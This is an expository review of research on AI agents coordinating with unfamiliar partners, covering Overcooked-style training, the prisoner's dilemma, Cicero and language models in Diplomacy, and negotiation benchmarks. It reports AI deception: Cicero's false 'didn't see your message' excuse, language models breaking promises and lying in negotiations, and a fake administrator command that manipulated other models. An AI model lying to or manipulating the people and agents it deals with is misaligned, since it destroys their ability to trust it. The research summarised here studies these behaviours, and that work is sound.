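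Kang and colleagues got less favourable results when they ran Cross-Environment Cooperation. Its cross-play scores were below those of Fictitious Co-Play in three of four standard kitchens (52 against 107 in one, 81 against 140 in another, and nearly equal in the third). Their own method, which trains agents in the test kitchen, did best in all four. Their method also did best in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people. Designers who know the kitchen in advance should probably train the agent there, with well-chosen partners. Training in varied kitchens is most useful when they don't know it.

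The new kitchens had different floor plans, but the recipe, the possible moves, their effects and the reward stayed the same in all 10¹⁷ of them. A different floor plan can call for a different division of labour, so these kitchens do test coordination in a new setting. But success in them gives little reason to expect the agent to cope if soup could burn or if each cook were rewarded separately.

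### Varying partners and settings together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two kinds of variety. Jha and colleagues had tried this with standard networks and had not got good results. Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Several agents learn separately by self-play, each across a large range of generated kitchens. The program saves early, middle and late versions of six of them as practice partners and keeps two other agents for testing.
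2. A new agent, the cooperator, practises with the saved partners, also across generated kitchens. The partners no longer learn.

The first stage produces partners that can work in any of the kitchens but still have different habits. In one standard kitchen, for example, some carry onions clockwise around the counter and others carry them anticlockwise. Training in varied kitchens had not removed these habits, so training with varied partners could still help.

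The cooperator also has an extra task during training. A recurrent neural network, which updates its internal state at every step, condenses what the agent has observed so far into a summary, *z*. From *z* and its own next action, the agent has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. That depends partly on what the partner does, so a good prediction requires some model of the partner as well as of the kitchen. The full training goal is

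expected score − λ × prediction error

where the score is an average over kitchens and partners, and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. When Zhang and colleagues removed this task, cross-play scores fell clearly.

They tested new partners and new settings separately in a foraging game, where two agents are rewarded only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new positions. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When both were new in this game, Cross-Environment Cooperation got about half the score of Cross-Environment Co-Play, so training in varied settings was not enough on its own. Cross-Environment Co-Play also came out ahead in the kitchens, both the five standard ones and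 100 generated ones absent from its training.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two standard kitchens. Each person played one short game with each of six agents, in random order and without practising with any of them first. Neither kitchen had appeared in the training of Cross-Environment Co-Play or Cross-Environment Cooperation, while the other four methods had trained in the kitchens used for the test. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average score. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and found that it frustrated them less and got in their way less often.

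This is good evidence that an agent trained without human data can work with strangers in an unfamiliar place. The comparison left out Kang and colleagues' method and E3T, which had beaten Cross-Environment Cooperation in Jha and colleagues' human study, so it doesn't establish which approach is best. Zhang and colleagues' kitchens, like Jha and colleagues', all follow one set of rules and differ only in how an episode starts. They name the limited variety of partners and settings as the main constraint on performance.

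### Adapting during the interaction

The cooperator's network does not change after training, but its summary *z* changes as it watches its partner. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from *z* whether the partner was an early, middle or late version. It did better than chance and improved over the episode. With human partners, its estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it could put an onion in the nearest pot, which would then need one more, or walk to another pot that needed only one to be full. With a skilled partner it used the nearest pot, but with a beginner it more often filled the other one, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

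Researchers call this adapting in context because the agent uses the record of the current interaction while its network stays fixed. In effect, the agent quickly builds a precedent, much as Haller and Crawford's players do. This can also solve problems that other-play cannot. For example, two agents might have to choose the same card from five that differ only in colour and position. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions, so no card stands out and the agents match one time in five.

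*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents seven steps in this game before the final choice. At each step, an agent receives a map of where its partner's attention was one step earlier. Training rewards the agent for attending to the object its partner will attend to next. This is roughly what two people do when they glance at an object and check whether the other is looking too. The method had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two harder games. However, the partner must supply the attention map, so with a person the agent would need something like an eye tracker.

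These agents all share the same goal. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, examined adaptation between agents with conflicting interests. It used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other player does, but both players are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played 100 rounds per episode, and each tried to maximise only its own reward.

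Each agent played half of its training episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and did not tell the agent who it was playing, so it had to work that out from the other player's moves. With both of the training methods they tried, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

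Weis and colleagues then changed the design in two ways. In one version, agents trained only with another learning agent. In the other, they knew from the start of each episode who the opponent was. Both versions ended in mutual defection. They explain why more information about the partner destroyed cooperation, starting from the fact that an agent that adapts can be extorted.

Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An extorter cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. The partner soon averages about 1 point per round if it always defects, but 1.8 if it always cooperates, in which case the extorter averages 3.8. A partner that looks for its best reply will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter gets more than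 twice as much.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in steps. An agent that had trained only with the simple programs learned to find a good reply within an episode. A new agent that trained against this one learned to extort it. When two extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both cooperated more. If an agent already knows who its opponent is, it never needs to learn to adapt, so its opponents have no adaptation to exploit.

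The result is encouraging because nobody programmed the agents to cooperate or gave them examples of it. But it covers only one game with two moves, and the simple programs all belong to one family, so here too the situations vary only within fixed rules.

### When there is too little time to learn

An agent cannot adapt to a partner before seeing the partner act. When Zhang and colleagues analysed how their agent adjusted to a partner's skill, they left out the first ten steps of each episode to give the agent time to form an estimate. A slow start does little harm over 200 steps of cooking, but two ambulance services that meet at an unfamiliar kind of accident may have no low-stakes period in which to learn each other's habits.

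In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Even a player who predicted the other perfectly would do better by defecting, because there is no later round in which the other could respond. Cooperation would require something outside the game, such as an enforceable agreement.

One-off problems with shared interests are easier. The agents still can't learn from each other, but they may be able to coordinate through a conspicuous option, such as the 0.9 lever, or a general habit, such as getting out of the other person's way. If neither is available, they need to talk or share some background.

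### When partners disagree about what is fair

Most research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners assumes that everyone shares a single reward, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes. Outside games, different agreements usually favor different partners. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that this creates a separate obstacle that remains even when everyone wants to cooperate and tries to be fair.

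Suppose A and B want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and neither is better for both. Stastny and colleagues compare principles for choosing between them.

| Principle | What it selects | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the highest total | Bach | 4 | 1 |
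| Egalitarian: the most for whoever gets least | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Nash: the highest product | One fair coin toss that both follow | 3 | 1.5 |

All three principles are impartial, meaning that they would select the same outcome if A and B swapped places. Impartiality rules out some outcomes. Given a choice between 15 for A and 10 for B, or 1 for A and 11 for B, every impartial principle would select the first, because even with its payoffs swapped (10 for A and 15 for B), it is better for both than the second. In a symmetrical game, such as the dinner example with payoffs of 2 and 1, all impartial principles select the shared coin toss. In asymmetrical games, reasonable principles can select different outcomes, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. This could happen if two companies separately trained negotiating systems with different ideas of fairness.

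They tested for it with cross-play in four repeated games. Two of these, including the prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually found it. The other two were asymmetrical bargaining games, in which cross-play scores fell a little when both agents followed the same principle and a great deal when they followed different ones. In one game, agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow another fair principle for cheating and punished it.

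As a remedy, they propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow more than one principle. In their version, the agent starts with one principle from a list of acceptable ones. If the partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only when the partner's behaviour fits no acceptable principle. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. If both lists contain the same two principles and both agents draw at random, their choices match half the time on each draw. Like Goyal and Janssen's coin-tossing partners, the agents need repeated attempts, so the policy works poorly in a single encounter.

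Flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose A's agent accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian principle, while B's accepts only the egalitarian one. They will settle on Stravinsky, and A will get 2 instead of the 4 it would have got from Bach. A's agent is right to give way, because otherwise it would get nothing. But A's designer may foresee this and list only the utilitarian principle, in the hope that B's agent will be the flexible one. If B's designer reasons the same way and lists only the egalitarian principle, both agents get nothing. The designers then have their own coordination problem in choosing which principles to list. With more data about its partner, an agent might learn which principle the partner follows, but that would not settle who should give way.

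Stastny and colleagues gave their agents a good deal of help by writing the list of principles and the switching rule by hand. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators have reason to misstate. Two parties might agree about fairness but disagree about the facts, such as how much a climate treaty would cost each of them, and no list of principles would resolve that. The agents in these games could only make moves and punish each other, so they couldn't explain why a proposal was fair. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can deliberate together about which principles to use.

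## Language models that negotiate in Diplomacy

When Diplomacy players can send each other private messages, they can say what they plan to do. If France tells Germany that it will attack Belgium from Burgundy, Germany can support the attack, and they don't need an existing convention about which of them moves in. But these messages are not always reliable, because promises in Diplomacy are not binding and a player sometimes gains by breaking one.

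A program that talks also needs a language its partners understand, and self-play alone doesn't provide one. Programs that learned to negotiate with copies of themselves have done well at the task, but people couldn't interpret their messages.

### How Cicero works

Meta's program Cicero learned its language from people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe starting with a language model trained on English text from the internet. It had 2.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They then fine-tuned it on games from the webDiplomacy site. Their records covered 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in all.

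During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders. An imitation policy trained on the human games estimates what people would do on this board after this conversation.
2. It improves the prediction by planning, with the same kind of penalty for departing from human play as in Diplodocus.
3. It chooses intended moves for itself and for the player it is writing to. Its own are the orders it currently plans to give. For the partner, it takes the orders that the partner is reasonably likely to give and selects the ones that are best for Cicero.
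4. The language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intended moves.
5. Filters reject candidates that make no sense, contradict the intended moves or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero revises the intended moves every time it sends or receives a message, and when the period ends it plays its latest plan.

Planning matters because a program that only imitated people would be easy to fool. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement, describes a player who says they are glad the program agreed to move its unit out of Paris, when it had agreed to nothing. In the human games, messages like this appeared only after a real agreement, so an imitator might well leave Paris, while a program that plans can work out that leaving would be a blunder.

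In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. Its next move depended on which of three replies England gave. When England accepted, Cicero estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England said it couldn't trust France, Cicero attacked. When England accepted on the condition that France also move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were.

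When it chooses its own orders, Cicero picks the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where *u* is the expected score, τ is the probability that a person would choose *a* after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose people would make an agreed move 50 times as often as some alternative. Cicero will still choose the alternative if its expected score is more than about 0.012 higher (0.003 × log 50), so the conversation constrains its moves only lightly. It mostly keeps its word because it plans first and then writes messages that fit the plan. A promise can still fail if a later message changes the plan.

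Training the language model to write messages that fit a plan required examples of messages paired with the senders' intentions, which the game records did not contain. The orders that players eventually gave are a poor substitute, since players lie and change their minds. So Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to predict orders from conversations that seemed truthful. They used it to label each message with the moves that both players would most likely have made if the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, the labels agreed with the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

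The plan made the messages better. Expert players rated unfiltered messages written for 126 situations. When the language model had only the conversation, 62 per cent of its messages were consistent with the board and 21 per cent were of notably high quality. When it also had the board and the intended moves, the figures were 87 and 37 per cent. The filters then removed many of the remaining errors, though in a test the filter for contradictions with the plan missed about a third of them.

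### What the league result leaves open

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The researchers did not tell the other players that Cicero was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

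Cicero's score was strong, but we can't tell from the score alone how much negotiation contributed. Diplodocus had averaged 26 to 27 per cent against people without communicating with them. The comparison is rough because the players and formats were different, but it suggests that good tactics might account for most of Cicero's score.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero filled all seven seats. In each game, only three copies could send messages. In a third of the games, these three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, random messages from old games replaced theirs.

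The condition limited to game actions did best, gaining a copy 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Starting as France, the easiest power to play, gained 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6) over starting as Russia, which was in the middle of the range, so the gain from starting position was about 14 times the gain from communicating.

This result is weaker evidence against the value of messages than it seems. The comparison was with random messages, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain over silence. The interval also includes a benefit of most of a supply centre, which matters when players start with three or four. Most importantly, copies of Cicero share the same habits, as copies of DORA do, so they have the least need to talk, and messages should be more valuable between strangers.

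### Cicero against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The people knew they would face a program but not which players it controlled. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games. Since Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Supply centre counts are better evidence of its tactical skill, because Cicero averaged more centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers. It averaged 7.9 centres to the humans' 1.0 as Austria, but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

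To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before negotiations began, and took Cicero's planned orders from its internal plans. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the receiver made a suggested move that was not in the receiver's original plan.

| Who made the suggestion | To whom | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
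| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero sometimes coordinated through talk, since about one in nine of its suggestions changed what a person did, but people were twice as good at it. This result and the games among copies make it likely that Cicero won mainly by tactics. A more direct test would be to silence Cicero in games where everyone else can talk.

People also trusted Cicero less. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They admitted to telling Cicero 273 lies and each other 45, although they sent Cicero only a little over twice as many messages. Yet an automatic check found that Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages, compared with 1.5 per cent of the messages people sent each other. About half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms, so the difference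 is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that Cicero was less reliable than people were.

Players may have distrusted Cicero partly because it was a program. By the end of a game, they were fairly good at telling which opponents were Cicero. It also sometimes contradicted itself, and players may have taken these mistakes for lies. The league players, who didn't know about the program, may have been easier to persuade.

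Cicero also misled people in a way that a count of broken commitments would miss. In Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that when it planned something another player would dislike, its candidate messages were honest about the plan. The filters rejected them all as harmful to its position, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often open with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". It had presumably learned this from human games, where people often say so after a silence. The excuse was false, but it worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

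### Models with no Diplomacy training

Larger language models can now play the full game without fine-tuning on it, though their pretraining text probably included discussions of Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board to a model in words. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't control. The model also receives a list of legal orders, a private diary, and a record of its relations with the other powers, on a scale from enemy to ally. After three rounds of messages, the model writes its orders.

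Each model in the main test played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Even small models could complete games, and larger ones generally scored higher. But between 6 and 14 per cent of orders were invalid, even though the models were given a list of legal ones. The models had particular trouble with support orders, which coordination in Diplomacy depends on. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors.

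Better instructions made a large difference. At first the models often ordered their units to hold their positions. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, pressing harder for attacks each time. The final version said that holding meant a zero per cent chance of winning. The share of hold orders from Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, fell from 59 to 24 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. A change that large is unlikely to be luck, even with samples of only 10 games.

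The model received no training between the 3 wins and the 9, so it could already play much better than it had been playing. It still got outside knowledge of the game from the prompt, whose writers had seen what the models were doing wrong. They supplied a page of advice, whereas Cicero's designers had used thousands of games. The model was also playing the most favourable power when it won the 9 games.

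The models were poor at keeping promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the promises that France made in eight games per model and check them against its next orders. On average, the four models they examined broke between 35 and 51 per cent. Promises of neutrality did best, with 10 to 30 per cent broken, while promises of support did worst, with 66 to 76 per cent broken. Some of these failures may have been incompetence, since a model that promises support and then writes an invalid order has broken its promise without any change of plan. A partner whose attack fails for lack of support is unlikely to care about the difference. (These percentages are shares of promises, so they are not comparable with Cicero's share of messages.)

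In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four-player games with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 when negotiation was allowed. Yao and colleagues suggest that the volume of messages disrupted o1's planning. Negotiation did help some models match their orders to a partner's. The success rate of orders supporting another player rose from 25 to 40 per cent for GPT-4o and from zero to 67 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but stayed at zero for o1. These rates are probably based on few orders, but they measure coordination through negotiation more directly than the final score does.

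Duffy and colleagues tested language models only against other language models. In one experiment, they set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations. Copies of Mistral-Small played the other powers. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked, and lies worked 11 per cent of the time. A message posing as an administrator's command, which ordered the receiver to obey Turkey, worked 31 per cent of the time. Hardly any human player would fall for that, so success against such opponents is weak evidence that a model could persuade people. Results against six copies of one model also can't show whether the model being tested would cope with partners who have different habits.

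### A small amount of fine-tuning

DipLLM, the fine-tuned model for play without messages, falls between Cicero and the untrained models in its use of Diplomacy data. Xu and colleagues built it on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It chooses orders for one unit at a time, and each choice takes account of the orders it has already chosen:

π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

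Here *s* is the board, *D* is the number of units and *a₁* is the first unit's order. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 10¹⁴ combinations to choose from. DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, so it makes ten choices among 26 options. Against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates human players, DipLLM scored 0.8 per cent with fine-tuning alone, 9.9 per cent with one-at-a-time choices alone and 29.4 per cent with both.

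The fine-tuning data came from games that DipNet played, and a search procedure estimated the value of each order. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned DipNet on the same games. DipNet was ahead at first because it had already been trained on Diplomacy, but DipLLM overtook it with 100 games and led by 6.7 per cent with 500. General pretraining apparently helped DipLLM improve more from each additional game.

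Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. They estimated Cicero's total from its use of computer processors, because Meta had not published an exact number. The figure also leaves out the human games used to train DipNet, which supplied both the practice games and the human anchor. DipLLM therefore shows that a pretrained model needs little further practice once another program has learned from human games, but not that it could do without those games.

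In games that also included general-purpose models, DipLLM scored 60.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 14.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Better prompts for the general-purpose models might have narrowed the gap, since prompts mattered a great deal in Duffy and colleagues' experiments. DipLLM cannot negotiate, so its lead came entirely from tactics.

### How people and models negotiate

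In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared the messages people and models write. They used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

All eight tactics correlated with gains in supply centres over the year. Discussing moves had the highest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and personal thoughts had the lowest (0.13). These correlations are weak. Even 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in gains, and a program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlations also don't establish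 that the tactics caused the gains. People who write more use more of every tactic, and keen players may both write more and play better. Still, it makes sense that discussing moves had the highest correlation, because two players can't match their orders without it.

Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. The largest model came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was furthest from it, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. None of the models matched people in offering reassurance or personal thoughts.

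Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages made the models write more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but less so in reassurance and personal thoughts. The messages came from periods in which the sender gained supply centres, so the models were copying successful players. Li and colleagues did not have the fine-tuned models play, and a more human style might not win more games or cooperation. A program can also learn what people say after a silence without learning when it is true, as Cicero's borrowed apology shows.

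### How much Diplomacy data each part needed

| | Cicero | DipLLM | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for tactics | 125,261 human games, plus self-play | A few hundred generated games, on top of a program trained on human games | Legal orders and written advice |
| Data for messages | 12.9 million human messages | None, as it cannot talk | None |
| Tested against people | Yes | No | No |

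The need for game-specific data has fallen most for writing messages. In 2022, Cicero's language model needed millions of examples and several filters to discuss Diplomacy sensibly. By 2025, general-purpose models could propose deals and respond to other players' offers without any such examples. About 18,000 messages were enough to change their style.

Tactics are harder to handle without data. DORA had shown that a program can learn them from the rules alone, but only with a great deal of simulated play. A language model not trained specifically for Diplomacy can play passably without that simulated play if someone explains what good play looks like. Because the tests had no human players, they don't show whether the model also predicts people well, which was the purpose of Cicero's human anchor.

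Trust doesn't seem to depend on the amount of data in the same way. Cicero had more human conversation to learn from than any of the other systems, but people who knew they were facing a program still distrusted it. A player earns trust largely through what they do in the current game, so training data can't supply it in advance. Cicero was also poorly equipped to earn trust because, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how they might affect a relationship later in the game. More records of old games would not be enough to correct this without a change in what the program plans for.

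## Language models in negotiations and games they were not trained for

Even if nobody has trained a language model to negotiate, its pretraining text contains a lot about negotiation. That text probably includes textbooks on bargaining, histories of treaty talks, advice on asking for a higher salary, and papers on how people behave in the standard games of economics. It gives the model indirect precedents, much as the story about Charles Street gives one to Lewis's two passengers. This makes a model's success hard to interpret, because the model may have worked out what to do or reproduced what others did.

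A language model's training text helps it more with an unseen case of a familiar kind than with an unseen kind of case. A job offer with new names and salary figures is an unseen case, but people have written about thousands of job offers, and the usual advice still applies. If the incentives differ from anything in the literature, the negotiation is an unseen kind of case, and the usual advice may be wrong. Most tests of language models use unseen cases of a familiar kind.

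### Checking for leaked test material

A test leaks when its text or its published results end up in the training data. Researchers usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs of leakage in how the model behaves. The simplest method is to ask the model about the test. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models a description of a game in which two players score points if they pick the same option. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked.

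The models know about such games but may not rely on that knowledge when they play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran five classic experiments on 12 small open models. Whether a model could name an experiment did not predict how it behaved in it.

A more informative check is to change the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer a good strategy. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it made sense to reject anything lower. Offers of 33 and 37 therefore distinguish models that copy human behaviour, which accept them, from models that follow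 the payoffs, which reject them.

Only one of the 12 models put its limit in the right place, and it was the only one trained to reason step by step before answering. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly the limit people set in the ordinary game. A third accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. An average rejection rate would have hidden these differences. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models, but the same method would work on them.

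### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases from a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has private instructions about what the possible terms are worth to them and what they get if they walk away. A program converts the final contract into points. The "pie" is the total value a deal adds to what the two sides would have had without it.

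Negotiators who have several issues to settle can increase their total gain by trading concessions, which they can't do when only the price is at stake. Suppose an early start is worth 6 points to an employer and the choice of office is worth 2, while a late start is worth 2 points to the candidate and the choice of office is worth 6. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 4 points. If the employer gets the early start and the candidate chooses the office, each gets 6.

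| Case | Negotiators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer with several issues | 23 pairs of students | Average pie of 0.874 on a normalised scale |
| The same job offer | Two copies of GPT-5 | Average pie of 0.960 |
| Property sale, price only | A student and GPT-5, 68 deals | GPT-5 got 60.3% of the pie |
| Another job offer, seven issues | A student and GPT-5, 40 deals | The student got 53.8% of the pie |

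GPT-5's lead in the property sale is too large to attribute to chance. In the seven-issue case, the students' small lead could easily be chance, even though they had taken a semester-long course and been coached on this type of negotiation just beforehand. With only 40 deals, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either side. The students always sold the property and GPT-5 always bought it, so its role may explain some of its lead. The 0.960 should also be read with caution because two copies of GPT-5 have the same tendencies, as copies of DORA do, and this may have helped them find a good contract.

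In the seven-issue case, GPT-5 used a planning aid that had it track what the other side wanted and plan each round before writing. The aid made little difference to GPT-5 in the first job offer but helped weaker models a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.800, significantly below the students, to 0.903. As with the rewritten prompts in Diplomacy, the model was already capable of better results than it had been getting.

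Zhu and colleagues adapted their cases from well-known business-school ones, so a model may have read the originals during training, or the teaching notes showing where the profitable trades are. Those notes would not reveal what a particular student was going to say, so live opponents are a better safeguard than a fixed exam. The students had studied similar cases too, so the results suggest that general pretraining can substitute for a good negotiation course, at least on the sort of cases the course teaches.

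Zhu and colleagues also found that the models lied. In negotiations between models without the planning aid, lie rates ranged from about 11 per cent for Grok 4 to 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23 per cent when the models negotiated several issues and 50 per cent when they negotiated only price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages lying because it relies on claims about costs and rival offers that the other side can't check. Parties dealing with each other for the first time have this problem in most negotiations, since neither has a record of the other's honesty.

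### Instructions that carry over

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT studied what makes a good negotiating agent across different cases. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an agent. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. Contestants could practise on a price negotiation and a lease, but the final round also included a job offer, a kind of case that was new to them, though hardly to the model.

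Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals in every type of case. In the cases with several issues, they also earned more points overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant ones got more. Part of this may be a selection effect, because warm agents may close difficult deals that colder agents would have abandoned, and those deals are probably less profitable. The overall winner combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques that only work on AI systems.

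The rule of thumb that warmth helps in human negotiation carried over to negotiations between programs, probably because the models had learned from text by people, who respond well to warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents, and the ratings that people and agents gave afterward were moderately correlated (0.54).

### Cooperation in held-out social situations

Unlike these two projects, the Concordia contest tested whether agents could cope with a group that already had its own way of doing things. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Twenty-five teams wrote software around Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The software could keep notes, do calculations and choose which prompts to send to the model.

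The agents had to handle five kinds of situation, all described in text. In one, friends with different favourite pubs choose where to go, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed. In another, workers decide whether to strike, which pays off only if enough of them join in. The others involved haggling merchants, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show built around games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams developed their agents on public examples, and the organisers scored them on 14 held-out examples with different places, times, group sizes and partners. Sometimes copies of the agent made up most of the group, and sometimes the agent was a visitor among strangers and had to work out their customs.

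The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent the organisers supplied. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a situation called for persuasion, following a convention, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several contestants reported that their agents had done much better on the public examples than on the held-out ones. The held-out examples were mostly new cases of the same five kinds, so even a modest shift hurt performance. The teams seem to have fitted their software too closely to the public examples. A small model from 2024 is a poor guide to what current models can do, but designers can make the same mistake with a better model.

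### Unfamiliar tactics

Negotiators can also face unfamiliar arguments even when the incentives are familiar. Microsoft researchers tested this in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues). A seller had ten items worth $4 each to it and $8 each to the buyer, so any price in between left both better off. When copies of GPT-5 negotiated 1,000 times without special tactics, every result fell in that range. The researchers then gave the buyers thousands of automatically generated tactics that few people would think of or fall for.

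GPT-5 then sold at a loss in 0.5 per cent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did so in 17.1 per cent. According to Huang and colleagues, the same models resisted well-known pressure tactics. They suspect the models had learned responses to those tactics from training data, but had none for the strange ones and defaulted to being helpful.

The leading models almost always resisted these tactics. But the count includes only sales below $4, so it would miss a seller that dropped its price from $6 to $4.10 in response to a strange argument. The average failure rate would also be misleading if an opponent discovered which tactics worked and used them repeatedly. The result shows that a model can have exact information about what a deal is worth to it and still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar argument.

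### Finding each other without talking

Negotiators can ask questions, but players who can't communicate have to rely on a shared idea of what stands out. Bin Tareaf notes that earlier work on repeated games, including *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata and colleagues (2025), had already found differences between how models and people play. More recent experiments have returned to the kind of question Schelling asked.

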